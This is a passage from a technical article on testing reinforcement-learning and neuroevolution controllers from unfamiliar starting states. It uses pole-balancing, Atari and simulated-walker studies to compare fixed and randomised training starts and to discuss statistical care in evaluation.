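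For some starts, it will remain unknown whether any controller could succeed, and these should stay in the test. Removing every start from which all the tested controllers fail would hide any weakness the controllers share. An evaluation should report two scores, one over all starts and one that excludes only those from which success is provably impossible.

### How many test starts

If a controller succeeds from a share p of the starts in the range, and a test draws n of them at random, the measured success rate has a standard error (its typical distance from p) of

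√(p(1 − p) / n).

If a controller succeeds from 70 per cent of starts, the success rate measured over eight test episodes has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 8), or about 0.16. Over a thousand episodes, the standard error falls to about 0.014, so the measured rate will probably be between 67 and 73 per cent.

Testing on only eight episodes is especially risky when choosing the best of many controllers. A controller that succeeds from 70 per cent of starts has about a 6 per cent chance (0.7⁸) of a perfect score. If an evolutionary algorithm tests a hundred such controllers, about six will get perfect scores by luck. Some experimenters therefore pick the winner of a run by post-evaluation, a fresh test of the finished controllers.

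Using the same test starts for every controller makes comparisons more precise. Suppose one controller succeeds from 70 per cent of starts and another from 75 per cent. If each is tested on a separate random set of 1,000 starts, the standard error of the difference is about 2.0 percentage points, so the true difference of 5 points is 2.5 standard errors. Now suppose both are tested on the same 1,000 starts, and only the first succeeds from 2 per cent of them and only the second from 7 per cent. The starts on which they agree cancel out, and the standard error falls to about 0.9 points. The difference is now more than five standard errors, with no extra episodes.

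### The two-by-two table

The next step is to train controllers in both ways and test each kind on both sets of starts. The table shows the share of starts from which each controller succeeds. It repeats three scores from the earlier invented example, in which 30 per cent of the test starts were hopeless, and adds a fourth, 0.96.

| | Tested on the fixed starts | Tested on random starts |
|---|---|---|
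| Trained on the fixed starts | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Trained on random starts | 0.96 | 0.68 |

The top row gives the generalisation gap, 0.50, and the right-hand column gives the randomisation benefit, 0.18. The left-hand column shows that randomised training lowers the score on the familiar starts by 0.04. That loss matters if the machine will nearly always begin from the standard position. The bottom row helps to interpret the gap when nobody knows how many starts are hopeless. The random-start controller scores 0.28 lower on random starts than on the fixed ones, which suggests that much of the fixed-start controller's gap arises because the random starts are harder, rather than because they are unfamiliar.

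Randomised training produced the better controller for random starts, but comparing only the top-left and bottom-right cells would make it look much worse, 0.68 against 1.00. That comparison is a common mistake because it tests each controller only on the kind of start it trained on.

The controllers in both rows should also get the same amount of training. *Learning and evolution* describes double-pole experiments in which every controller ran for eight episodes per evaluation, whether the starts were fixed or random. If the random-start controllers had run for more episodes, any advantage could have come from the extra experience.

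### Repeating the training

The standard error above covers only the choice of test starts. Training the same kind of network again, with different initial weights and random choices, can change the result far more. Among the 50 evolved networks that Whitley and colleagues tested, the standard deviation of the score was 89 starts out of 625, or 14 percentage points. The sampling error for a single network on 625 random starts is at most two points. Testing one network on 10,000 starts would therefore measure that network precisely but give little information about the training method.

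A standard deviation of 89 starts gives the average over five training runs a standard error of about 40 starts, and the average over fifty a standard error of about 13. Nicolau and colleagues found an even wider spread. Their best controller succeeded from 422 starts, while the worst from the same set of 50 runs succeeded from only three.

Failed training runs belong in the report as well. In the comparison by Whitley and colleagues, the reinforcement learning method, called the adaptive heuristic critic, learned to balance the pole in only 33 of 50 attempts. They tested only the networks that had learned, and their median score was 196. Someone who trained a single network this way would have had about a one in three chance of it failing to learn the task.

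### Feedback control or a memorised sequence

A controller can succeed from its training start without using the current state. In a deterministic simulator, the same actions from the same start always produce the same result, so an open-loop sequence, a list of actions played in order, can earn a perfect score.

A simple check is to record the actions from a successful episode and replay them. From the original start, the replay should reproduce the episode exactly, which confirms that the simulator is deterministic. The experimenter then shifts the start slightly and runs both the recording and the live controller. If the controller succeeds and the recording fails, the controller is using feedback. If both succeed, either the shift was too small or the task doesn't require feedback. If both fail, the controller may be open-loop, or its feedback may be poor in that state.

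Pole balancing clearly distinguishes a controller that replays a recorded sequence of pushes from one that responds to the state. For the cart and pole that Whitley and colleagues simulated, a small difference between two starting angles grows under identical pushes at a rate set by gravity and the pole's length. In a linear approximation, a difference of 0.1 degrees grows to 12 degrees in about 1.4 seconds. No recorded sequence could balance the pole for 20 seconds from many different starts, so a controller that does this must be responding to the state, though it may still respond badly from other starts.

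Changing the starting state tests the controller only at the beginning of an episode. The experimenter can also change an angle or a velocity halfway through, or force the controller to take a few random actions. The experimenter can also repeat the previous action at random moments, so that the timing of any memorised sequence soon goes wrong.

### What Atari games taught

Reinforcement learning researchers had to face this problem because of Atari games. The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain that programmers made up for this by advancing a number generator on every frame, including the title screen, so a human player's delay before starting changed the game that followed. A computer player that starts at the same moment every time always gets the same game.

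*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) examines the Brute, an algorithm that exploits this. The Brute stores every history of actions and screens it has met in a tree, follows the best branch, and occasionally tries a random action to find a better one. It learns nothing that carries over to a similar screen with a different history. Even so, in an earlier comparison it outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

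Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN, which trains a neural network to estimate how much reward each action will lead to. They ran both in the ordinary deterministic games and with "sticky actions", where at each step the game has a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
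|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in *Asterix* and *Space Invaders*. With them, it lost about 90 per cent or more of its score in both games, while DQN's scores barely changed. Each score comes from an algorithm trained and tested with the same setting, so the table shows whether an algorithm can learn with sticky actions, not whether a controller trained without them still works when they are added.

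Hausknecht and Stone tested two trained neural networks for each of 61 games. One had evolved in a deterministic version of the game, the other in a version where 0.5 per cent of actions were random. The networks from the deterministic games had memorised sequences of actions, and Hausknecht and Stone thought an ideal test would lower those networks' scores without affecting the others. Repeating actions at random came closest. Replacing actions with random ones also disrupted the memorising networks, even at a rate of 0.5 per cent, but it harmed the other networks more than repeating actions did.

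Hausknecht and Stone also started each game with a random number of "no-op" actions, which do nothing, ranging from 0 to 499. This changed the memorising networks' scores in every game except *Pitfall*, where they scored zero either way. It also greatly lowered the scores of the networks that had evolved with random actions, and Hausknecht and Stone concluded that the method might be too harsh. But practice with occasional random actions may not have prepared those networks for new starts. If so, anyone who needs a controller that copes with varied starts should interpret the low scores as a weakness in the networks rather than a fault in the test.

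Machado and colleagues list the weaknesses of testing only with new starts. A few no-ops make the simplest memorised sequence fail, but the game is deterministic after that. If the number of no-ops runs from 0 to 30, there are at most 31 starts, and an algorithm like the Brute can memorise a sequence for each. In *Freeway*, no-ops at the beginning have no effect.

"Human starts" begin the test at points saved from a person's game and cover much more varied situations. The game is still deterministic after the start, and the choice of starting points can introduce bias. Scores from different points are also hard to compare, because a player can score 21 in a full game of *Pong* but not from a start late in the game.

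Sticky actions add mild variation throughout the episode. On average, the game carries out a new action a third of a frame late, and the player can choose a different action during the delay. This matters in *Q\*bert*, where one wrong move can send the character off the edge of a pyramid. A random action might cause that jump, but a repeated action usually continues something the player had just chosen to do.

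This mildness limits what the test can detect. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) showed this with neural networks that collected objects in mazes. The best networks trained on ten mazes scored 2.1, the highest possible score, on those mazes and about −0.1 on new ones, while the best trained on 10,000 mazes scored 2.1 on both. Networks that did badly in new mazes still scored well in their training mazes when the researchers added sticky actions, moved the player's starting position, or did both. These networks responded to what they observed, so small disturbances did not make them fail, but their responses suited only the mazes they had trained on. Zhang and colleagues recommend separate training and test sets even when the environment is random.

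Common software implements only part of this advice. *Dopamine* (2018), a framework for reinforcement learning research, turns on sticky actions by default. Its developers found that sticky actions usually lower scores but don't change the ranking of the two methods they compared. Sticky actions discourage memorisation, but each game still begins in the same state every time. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* varies the start, but only within a narrow range by default. Researchers using either one have to set up their own test if they want a demanding test of new starts.

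### States a controller could reach but normally doesn't

Witty and colleagues built a more demanding test around *Amidar*, an Atari game similar to *Pac-Man*. The player earns reward the first time it crosses each of 88 line segments, and the episode ends if it touches one of five enemies. The game always starts the same way. They trained an agent with an advanced version of DQN, then tested it both from unfamiliar states it could have reached by acting differently and from unfamiliar states that normal play cannot produce.

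The researchers reached the first kind in three ways. In the first, four people played 30 games each, and the researchers chose 75 long games and saved each at nine points, from 100 to 900 steps in. In the second, called "agent swaps", a differently trained agent played to one of those points and then handed over to the agent under test. In the third, the agent under test played to one of those points itself, then took 10 or 20 random actions before resuming control.

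For the second kind, the researchers wrote their own version of the game that let them change one thing at a time. They moved the player to a random position, marked up to four segments as already crossed, added a segment, shifted an enemy along its path or removed some of the enemies. In the ordinary game, a player can never be in the middle of the board with no crossed segments behind it, but the rules still apply from there and just as much reward is available.

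Witty and colleagues measured the agent's total reward and its error in predicting that reward. The prediction error is useful because it doesn't require knowing how much reward a perfect player could collect from a given state. From the normal start, the errors were small and about equally split between overestimates and underestimates. From both kinds of unfamiliar state, the agent always predicted more reward than it got, and the conditions with the largest overestimates had the lowest rewards. But a small error alone doesn't prove that an agent plays well, because an agent can correctly predict that it will collect nothing.

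Episodes that started from states normal play cannot produce were consistently shorter and had larger overestimates. The worst cases were random player positions and segments already marked as crossed. The agent mostly stood still and often failed to cross a single segment before the episode ended. In one example, marking one segment as crossed cut the reward by a factor of about ten, although it left the player no further from finishing the level.

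The benchmark agents, each trained on one of these conditions, indicate how much reward was available. The one trained on random player positions earned 90 per cent of the standard agent's normal reward, and the one trained with segments already crossed earned 77 per cent, so good play was possible in both conditions. The benchmark agent for games with missing enemies earned only 14 per cent. Fewer enemies should make the game easier, so this result probably reflects poor training rather than a limit on the available reward.

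Beginning every episode with 50 random actions was the most effective of several changes to training. It almost doubled the reward from the human starts and from all the states that normal play can't produce, and the agent also did better than the standard one from the normal start. Smaller networks improved generalisation in some cases. Agents saved earlier in training did slightly better in unfamiliar states than the fully trained one, even though they scored lower from the normal start.

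## What pole-balancing and robot evolution experiments found

Much of the direct evidence from neuroevolution comes from the double-pole experiments that Pagliuca and colleagues published in 2018. They evolved controllers with six methods, using either eight fixed starts or eight random ones, and tested them all on random starts. Evolving controllers from random starts usually produced better ones, but not with every method.

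### Six methods and three tasks

Pagliuca and colleagues ran evolution 30 times for each combination of method, task and kind of start, with 16 million episodes per run. They then tested the best network from each run on 1,000 random starts, drawn from the same ranges as in random-start training. They scored the networks as in training, by the average fraction of 1,000 steps survived.

The methods differ in how they create new networks and choose which to keep:

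- NEAT starts with a minimal network and adds neurons and connections as evolution proceeds.
- CoSyNE keeps a separate pool of candidate values for each weight and builds a network by taking one value from every pool.
- CGPANN also evolves the network's structure. It makes four mutated copies of a single parent and keeps the best of the five.
- xNES keeps one central network, tries random variations of it and moves it in the direction that scored better.
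- SSS mutates each of 20 parents once and keeps the best 20 of the resulting 40. It can add noise to the fitness scores, so that weaker networks sometimes survive.
- PSHC puts each of 20 networks through its own series of mutations, and occasionally replaces the worst network with a copy of the best.

Pagliuca and colleagues designed SSS and PSHC themselves. On the long-pole task, they dropped the three methods that had done worst on the other tasks and added PSHC*, a version of PSHC that can also remove and restore connections.

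In the table, "test" means the 1,000 random starts, and the last two columns give the generalisation gap and the randomisation benefit.

| Task | Method | Fixed starts, training | Fixed starts, test | Random starts, training | Random starts, test | Gap | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | NEAT | 0.879 | 0.397 | 0.696 | 0.710 | 0.482 | 0.313 |
| Standard | CoSyNE | 0.971 | 0.701 | 0.911 | 0.699 | 0.270 | −0.002 |
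| Standard | CGPANN | 0.967 | 0.693 | 0.824 | 0.613 | 0.274 | −0.080 |
| Standard | xNES | 1.000 | 0.717 | 0.889 | 0.897 | 0.283 | 0.180 |
| Standard | SSS | 1.000 | 0.821 | 1.000 | 0.906 | 0.179 | 0.085 |
| Standard | PSHC | 1.000 | 0.785 | 1.000 | 0.807 | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Delayed | NEAT | 0.292 | 0.038 | 0.300 | 0.037 | 0.254 | −0.001 |
| Delayed | CoSyNE | 0.589 | 0.453 | 0.642 | 0.434 | 0.136 | −0.019 |
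| Delayed | CGPANN | 0.206 | 0.077 | 0.367 | 0.284 | 0.129 | 0.207 |
| Delayed | xNES | 0.943 | 0.692 | 0.992 | 0.911 | 0.251 | 0.219 |
| Delayed | SSS | 0.996 | 0.756 | 1.000 | 0.873 | 0.240 | 0.117 |
| Delayed | PSHC | 1.000 | 0.685 | 1.000 | 0.755 | 0.315 | 0.070 |
| Long | xNES | 0.842 | 0.220 | 0.502 | 0.520 | 0.622 | 0.300 |
| Long | SSS | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.664 | 0.431 | 0.555 | 0.184 |
| Long | PSHC | 0.799 | 0.209 | 0.693 | 0.312 | 0.590 | 0.103 |
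| Long | PSHC* | 0.715 | 0.238 | 0.602 | 0.335 | 0.477 | 0.097 |

### What the scores mean

All 16 groups of fixed-start controllers scored lower on the test than in training, and training from random starts raised the test score in 12 of the 16 comparisons. With xNES on the standard task, the fixed-start controllers were perfect in training but failed from an average of 304 of the 1,000 test starts, compared with 116 for the random-start controllers.

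NEAT gained the most from random starts, 0.313, because its fixed-start controllers did so badly on the test. Even with random starts, it scored slightly below the fixed-start controllers from xNES, SSS and PSHC, so switching to any of those methods would have helped more than randomising NEAT's starts.

When fixed-start controllers failed, they usually failed quickly. The xNES controllers on the standard task balanced the poles for the whole episode from 696 test starts, which account for 0.696 of their 0.717 score. The other 304 starts add only 0.021, so the average failed episode lasted about 70 steps, or 1.4 seconds. On the long-pole task, the same calculation gives about 0.7 seconds. Most of these controllers therefore failed to recover from the starting state, rather than losing their balance later.

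Some of the test starts may have been impossible for any controller. On the standard task, the random-start SSS controllers succeeded from 893 starts on average, so at most about 11 per cent can be impossible. Impossible starts therefore account for no more than about 0.11 of the 0.283 gap for xNES. The long-pole task is harder to interpret, because even the best group succeeded from only 493 starts on average. Up to half of the starts could be impossible, which could account for most of the 0.622 gap. Impossible starts don't affect the benefit of 0.300.

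The scores in the two training columns come from different starts, so the drop for xNES from 1.000 to 0.889 doesn't mean that random starts produced worse controllers. The perfect random-start training score for SSS is also misleading, because a controller that succeeds from 89.3 per cent of starts has about a 40 per cent chance of passing eight random ones. Training scores weren't inflated in every group. On the standard task, for example, xNES and NEAT scored slightly lower in training than on the test.

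### Where random starts did not help

Random starts significantly improved generalisation on all three tasks for xNES, SSS and PSHC, the only methods Pagliuca and colleagues tested for significance. They write that generalisation improved "in all cases", but CoSyNE did not improve on the standard task and scored slightly lower on the delayed one. NEAT did not improve on the delayed task, and CGPANN's test score on the standard task fell from 0.693 to 0.613. Without a significance test or a measure of the spread between runs, it is hard to know how much of that fall was due to chance.

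NEAT's result on the delayed task is the easiest to explain. Neither group balanced the poles for a full episode from any test start, so NEAT had not learned the task under either condition. Pagliuca and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not fully tune NEAT because it has too many settings.

CGPANN may have suffered because random starts make networks harder to rank. Panait and Luke describe the general problem in *Methods for Evolving Robust Programs*. If each candidate gets its own random training cases, a better one may score worse because its cases were harder. CGPANN keeps only one parent, so a lucky offspring can replace a better network. SSS keeps 20 parents, so it is less likely to lose all its good networks at once.

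Pagliuca and colleagues did not test this explanation, and CGPANN's benefit of 0.207 on the delayed task counts against a simple version of it. The tuning also differed between fixed and random starts. On the standard task, CGPANN's best mutation rate fell from 20 per cent with fixed starts to 1 per cent with random ones, and the number of connections into each neuron changed too.

In 2003, Panait and Luke compared fixed and redrawn training cases in genetic programming, which evolves computer programs. Their problems included fitting a formula to data and computing logical functions, so the results are only indirectly relevant to controllers' starting conditions. They concluded that the best way to choose training cases may depend on the problem.

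### Noise and tuning as rival explanations

Pagliuca and colleagues tested the idea that random starts help partly because they make fitness noisy. An easy set of starts raises a network's measured fitness and a hard set lowers it, which has much the same effect as adding a random number to the score. They therefore compared fixed-start training with and without added noise. On the delayed task, noise raised the training score from 0.867 to 0.996 for SSS and from 0.823 to 1.0 for PSHC. On the long-pole task, it raised PSHC's score from 0.479 to 0.799. On the standard task, both methods scored 1.0 with or without noise.

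These are training scores, so they are evidence that noise can improve the search, but not that it prepares a controller for new starts. In the main table, the fixed-start scores for SSS and PSHC already include the best level of added noise, yet random starts still gave higher test scores in all six comparisons. On the standard task, SSS used the same noise setting in both conditions, and the benefit of random starts was 0.085. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the benefit.

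Noise does not always help. In 2023, *Learning and evolution* reported that adding noise lowered the score of fixed-start SSS controllers from 0.996 to 0.840. Compared with the 2018 runs, those runs had a far smaller budget and lacked the final phase, in which the program switched off the noise and reduced the mutation rate.

Tuning doesn't explain the benefit for SSS either. The published random-start scores come from the settings with the highest test scores, so they are slightly inflated. But across the 30 combinations of mutation rate and noise that Pagliuca and colleagues list for the standard task, random-start test scores ranged from 0.870 to 0.906, all above the fixed-start score of 0.821. On the delayed task, 35 of 40 combinations scored above the fixed-start score of 0.756.

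SSS also ran for fewer generations under random starts, about 50,000 compared with 100,000 in the fixed condition. A parent's old score came from different starts, so the program retested every parent in each generation, which used half of its episodes. With random starts, it still produced controllers that did better on the test.

### Eight fixed starts compared with random ones

Unlike the random starts, the fixed starts repeat, and each disturbs only one of the six variables. The fixed-start controllers may therefore have failed because they practised too few starts, or because none of those starts combined several disturbances. An experimenter could separate these explanations by drawing eight starts once from the full six-variable range and reusing them. *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions* includes a fixed set of this kind, but it also varies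 the surface under the cart.

The last two fixed starts may also be misreported. The published table lists them as short-pole leans of 0.135 radians, but *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution*, a closely related study, gives 0.135 as the limit on the poles' angular velocities, as do Pagliuca and colleagues when describing the older 625-start test. Two column headings in the table may have been swapped. If so, the long pole was swinging in these two starts and the fixed-start controllers did practise with a moving pole, though each start still disturbed only one variable.

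The test favours the random-start controllers because its starting conditions come from the same ranges they were trained on. This is appropriate if the machine will start from anywhere in those ranges. The results don't show what happens outside those ranges, such as when the cart starts closer to the end of the track or the poles are swinging faster.

Pagliuca and colleagues didn't report how random-start controllers do on the eight fixed starts, but *Learning and evolution* did for three methods: a version of SSS, a hill climber (which keeps a mutation unless it lowers the score), and a combination of the two. All the scores in this table come from those eight starts.

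| Method | Trained on fixed starts | Trained on random starts |
|---|---|---|
| SSS | 0.996 | 0.903 |
| Hill climber | 0.891 | 0.614 |
| SSS with hill climbing | 0.991 | 0.939 |

Training from random starts lowered the score on the fixed starts by 0.05 to 0.28. Fixed-start controllers handled these starts almost perfectly, so they are solvable. They also lie on the edges of the range used for random training, so a controller can train on a range of starts and still fail from parts of it.

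The loss might be smaller with more training. Each run in *Learning and evolution* was limited to 50 million simulated steps, while the 16 million episodes of up to 1,000 steps used in 2018 could take up to 16 billion. The population sizes also differed, with 200 networks for the fixed starts and 50 for the random ones, so the difference in starts may not explain the whole loss.

### One start is much cheaper

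Pagliuca and colleagues also trained controllers from a single start, but these comparisons don't include those controllers. The training used the classic version of the task, in which the long pole leans 4 degrees and the other five variables are zero. All six methods solved it in all 50 runs. The table compares the average number of episodes they needed to solve it with the number they needed to reach a fitness of 0.9 on the eight fixed starts.

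| Method | One classic start | Eight fixed starts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| xNES | 395 | 490,667 | 1,240 |
| PSHC | 563 | 405,333 | 720 |
| CoSyNE | 1,257 | 256,000 | 200 |
| SSS | 1,557 | 192,000 | 120 |
| CGPANN | 6,885 | 2,389,333 | 350 |
| NEAT | 7,743 | 234,667 | 30 |

The ratios are only a rough measure of how much more training the extra starts required, because the conditions differed in other ways. A solution to the classic task had to balance the poles for 100,000 steps, while an episode in the eight-start version lasted at most 1,000. The networks were smaller in the classic task, and for xNES they had no internal neurons. Pagliuca and colleagues also chose the settings for the classic task to minimise the number of episodes.

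Even so, speed on the classic task did not reliably predict speed on the harder one. xNES fell from first place to fifth, and NEAT rose from last to second. Speed on the eight starts did not predict generalisation either. NEAT reached 0.9 sooner than xNES, but its fixed-start controllers scored only 0.397 on the test, compared with 0.717 for xNES. Benchmarks that count only the episodes needed to solve a task therefore give little information about how controllers will handle other starts.

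Pagliuca and colleagues didn't report test scores for the controllers from the classic task, so their results can't show how much worse it is to train from one start than from eight. *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution* observes that controllers evolved from the classic start generalise to some extent, because they must also balance the poles from the states they pass through. A single start also allows brittle solutions, including some that rely on oscillating the cart rapidly.

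*Optimal Neuron Selection* (2015) shows how much controllers that solve the double-pole task can differ in the number of starts they succeed from. It used echo state networks, a type of reservoir computer. One configuration needed only 320 evaluations, and its solutions succeeded from an average of 304 of the 625 starts in the older generalisation test. Another needed 1,600 evaluations, but its solutions succeeded from an average of 478.

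### Earlier work on robots and evolved programs

Researchers in genetic programming encountered brittle controllers long before these pole-balancing comparisons. One of the earliest examples is Reynolds's *Evolution of Corridor Following Behavior in a Noisy World* (1994). Chongstitvatana reports in *Using Perturbation to Improve Robustness of Solutions Generated by Genetic Programming* that Reynolds had earlier tried and failed to evolve robust obstacle-avoidance programs with errors in the robot's sensors and motors. He succeeded once he simplified the problem by fixing the placement of the sensors. Reynolds concluded that noise discourages brittle solutions. This supports training under varied conditions, but Reynolds varied sensing and movement, so it is not a direct test of random starts.

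Moore and Garcia (1997), in *A Genetic Programming Approach to Strategy Optimization*, studied a problem in which starting conditions matter more directly. They evolved programs that steer an aircraft away from a faster, more agile missile, and the programs had to work from a wide range of relative starting positions. The missile steers to keep a constant line-of-sight angle to the aircraft. The aircraft survives if it stays outside the missile's lethal radius until the missile reaches the limit of its range.

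Moore, in *A Genetic Programming Methodology for Strategy Optimization Under Uncertainty*, reports that the best programs were often brittle in situations their training had not covered. Moore therefore aimed to compare a fixed set of training encounters with a new random set in each generation. Early tests in genetic programming suggested that redrawing the set raised the final programs' average performance and made it vary less between runs. Most of the later double-pole results went in the same direction.

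Computing time was a serious constraint. Moore later explained that a typical encounter lasted 20 seconds and the program ran 50 times per second, so testing one program against one missile took 1,000 executions, and testing it against a training set of 50 missiles took 50,000. Runs often took several days on the computers of the time. Moore then tested the final programs on a separate, larger set of missiles.

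Chongstitvatana's experiments from the late 1990s give more detailed results, but they varied the obstacles and kept the start fixed. A program had to guide a simulated robot across a cluttered area to a target. When 10 per cent of the obstacles were moved by 5 units, the robot's radius, programs evolved in one layout reached the target in 65 per cent of tests. Training on five layouts made no difference, but training on ten raised the success rate to 74 per cent, and training on fifty raised it to 93 per cent.

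The programs trained on fifty layouts had fifty times as many simulated runs as those trained on one, because the population size and number of generations stayed the same. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from extra training. A second experiment removed this difference by always using ten training layouts and changing only the share of obstacles that moved between them. Greater variety still helped. Raising the share from 10 to 50 per cent increased success from 74 to 84 per cent when a tenth of the obstacles moved in the test, and from 49 to 70 per cent when three tenths did.

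Chongstitvatana also looked for the cause by recording the sequence of actions in each pass through a program. In the easier tests, 72 per cent of the distinct sequences from programs trained on one layout had already occurred in training, compared with 98 per cent for programs trained on fifty. Successful test runs also reused more sequences from training than failed ones did. This fits the idea that programs fail in situations that did not occur in training. However, mistakes could also cause the new sequences, because a robot that makes one may end up somewhere unfamiliar.

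Kuscu (1998), in *Promoting Generalisation of Learned Behaviours in Genetic Programming*, found similar brittleness in programs for the artificial ant, a standard problem in which a simulated ant has to follow a trail of food. Chongstitvatana also cites Ito, Iba and Kimura, who worked on a box-moving robot and attributed robustness to redundancy in the evolved programs. A controller's structure may therefore matter as well as the situations it is trained on.

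*When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) compared neuroevolution with reinforcement learning on sequences of increasingly difficult tasks. In one, a robot learned to move over open ground and then had to cross higher and higher obstacles. Neuroevolution often did better than reinforcement learning, and NEAT performed well on many of the tasks, in contrast to its poor results in 2018. Many of neuroevolution's advantages disappeared when the robot's body became more complex. These experiments changed the task, not only the starting state, so they can't show whether NEAT's controllers would now cope better with new starting states.

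## What reinforcement learning experiments found

Reinforcement learning researchers have tested simulated walkers, agents in grid mazes and robot arms from new starting states. Controllers trained on a narrow set of starts usually did much worse from new ones. Fewer experiments also trained controllers on a wider set of starts, which is necessary for measuring how much randomising the starts helps, and some changed the task or the training method at the same time.

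### Four simulated walkers

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) ran the most direct test in *Learning to Locomote*. They trained controllers to move four bodies forward in the Bullet physics simulator: the four-legged Ant, the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2D, and the one-legged Hopper. They used TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate the return that will follow. They ran each experiment ten times and averaged the results.

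By default, the simulator picks each joint's starting angle at random between −0.1 and 0.1, so the body begins in nearly the same posture every time. Reda and colleagues widened the range with a parameter κ, which multiplies the joint's limits. If a joint can move between −1 and 0.5 radians, for example, a κ of 0.3 gives starting angles between −0.3 and 0.15. They trained some controllers on the narrow default starts, labelled κ = 0, and others at each wider setting, then tested both kinds on the wider starts.

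Controllers trained from narrow starts scored 3,422 for Ant, 2,808 for HalfCheetah, 2,300 for Hopper and 2,459 for Walker2D when tested from those starts. The table gives the average return from wider starts, and the gap is how much lower the narrow-start controllers scored there.

| Body | κ in the test | Trained on narrow starts | Trained on matching starts | Gap | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
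| Ant | 1 | 1,647 | 3,139 | 1,775 | 1,492 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 2,118 | 2,002 | 690 | −116 |
| Hopper | 0.2 | 1,287 | 1,623 | 1,014 | 336 |
| Hopper | 0.3 | 761 | 1,358 | 1,539 | 596 |
| Hopper | 0.4 | 397 | 995 | 1,903 | 598 |
| Hopper | 0.5 | 326 | 529 | 1,975 | 203 |
| Hopper | 1 | 326 | 529 | 1,975 | 203 |
| Walker2D | 0.3 | 644 | 2,359 | 1,815 | 1,715 |
| Walker2D | 0.5 | 199 | 1,793 | 2,260 | 1,593 |
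| Walker2D | 0.6 | 131 | 1,497 | 2,328 | 1,366 |
| Walker2D | 0.7 | 61 | 1,256 | 2,399 | 1,195 |
| Walker2D | 1 | 10 | 585 | 2,450 | 575 |

Only the starting posture changed, so this experiment measures both the gap and the benefit of randomisation. In Walker2D at κ = 0.3, controllers trained on narrow starts scored 2,459 from narrow starts but 644 from the wider ones. Controllers trained on the wider starts scored 2,359 from them, 4 per cent below 2,459. The wider starts were therefore almost as easy for a controller that had practised them, and lack of practice accounts for nearly all of the first group's fall in score.

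At κ = 0.6, the scores were 131 and 1,497. Beyond 0.3, the gap keeps growing but the benefit shrinks, because the controllers trained on wide starts also do worse. Some of the more extreme postures may make a fall unavoidable. Reda and colleagues suggest that wide starts also make learning harder, because early experience comes from unconnected parts of the state space. The scores don't show how much each cause contributes, so it is unclear how much of the 2,450-point gap at κ = 1 a better controller could close.

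Hopper follows a similar pattern up to κ = 0.4. In the published table, its rows for κ = 0.5 and κ = 1 are identical to two decimal places, even though the second range is twice as wide. At least one row is probably a copying error, so neither is safe to rely on.

The exception is HalfCheetah, where controllers trained on narrow starts scored 2,118 from the widest starts, compared with 2,002 for controllers trained on the widest starts. The difference is about 6 per cent, and the table does not show how much scores varied between runs, so it may be due to chance.

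Reda and colleagues believe that wide starts had little effect on learning for HalfCheetah and Ant because both bodies are statically stable and soon settle into similar states. This fits HalfCheetah's test scores fairly well, but it doesn't explain why Ant controllers trained on narrow starts lost about half their return when tested from wide ones. Ant controllers trained on wide starts scored only 8 per cent below those trained and tested on narrow starts. Ant's stability may have made wide starts easy to learn from without removing the need to train on them.

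The published results don't include the wide-start controllers' scores on the narrow starts, so they don't show how much randomised training would reduce performance for a robot that always begins in the standard posture. Reda and colleagues report that wider starts slowed learning and lowered the final return for most of the bodies, but in those comparisons they tested each controller on the kind of start it was trained on.

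### More starts and wider starts

Two years earlier, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau varied both the number of training starts and the width of the test range in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They set the number of starts using random seeds, which determine a simulator's random choices. Each seed gives one starting state, so every episode begins from the same state when there is one training seed, and from one of 100 states when there are 100. They tested every controller on 100 new seeds and averaged the results over five training runs.

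In Acrobot, a two-link pendulum has to swing its tip above a set height using a motor at the middle joint. Controllers trained on few seeds had a clear generalisation gap, which mostly disappeared with about ten seeds. Without added sensor noise, the average test score rose from −130 with one training seed to −101 with ten, then fell to −108 with 100. Only the start varied between seeds, so these results are evidence of both a gap when training on few starts and a benefit from varying them.

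The cart-pole controllers had no visible gap when they received the four numbers that describe the state, even with a single training seed. This is weak evidence that one start is enough, because the test starts came from the same narrow range as the training starts and the controllers weren't very good. In tests without sensor noise, they averaged between 90 and 146 steps, or less than three simulated seconds. When Zhang, Ballas and Pineau gave the controllers pictures of the cart and pole instead, a gap appeared.

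The experiments also included two kinds of robot arm. In Reacher, the arm has to touch a target, and there was little or no gap between performance on training seeds and on new seeds. In Thrower, the arm has to throw a ball into a box. Controllers trained on one or two seeds did badly on new seeds, but five seeds were enough for good results. When there were five boxes and a number in the state indicated the correct one, a gap remained after training on 100 seeds.

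The seed also changes the goal's position in both arm tasks, so these results do not isolate the effect of the starting state. A Thrower controller trained on one seed has practised throwing to only one place.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau widened the test range for Thrower by multiplying each starting state by a constant. The table gives the average returns (closer to zero is better).

| Training seeds | ×1 | ×5 | ×10 | ×20 | ×100 |
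|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 | −95.5 | −97.2 | −101.1 | −110.3 |
| 2 | −74.6 | −77.9 | −78.4 | −78.4 | −84.8 |
| 5 | −52.8 | −53.6 | −54.7 | −53.9 | −64.5 |
| 10 | −53.7 | −53.7 | −54.1 | −56.7 | −70.7 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −49.2 | −51.4 | −50.3 | −58.9 |

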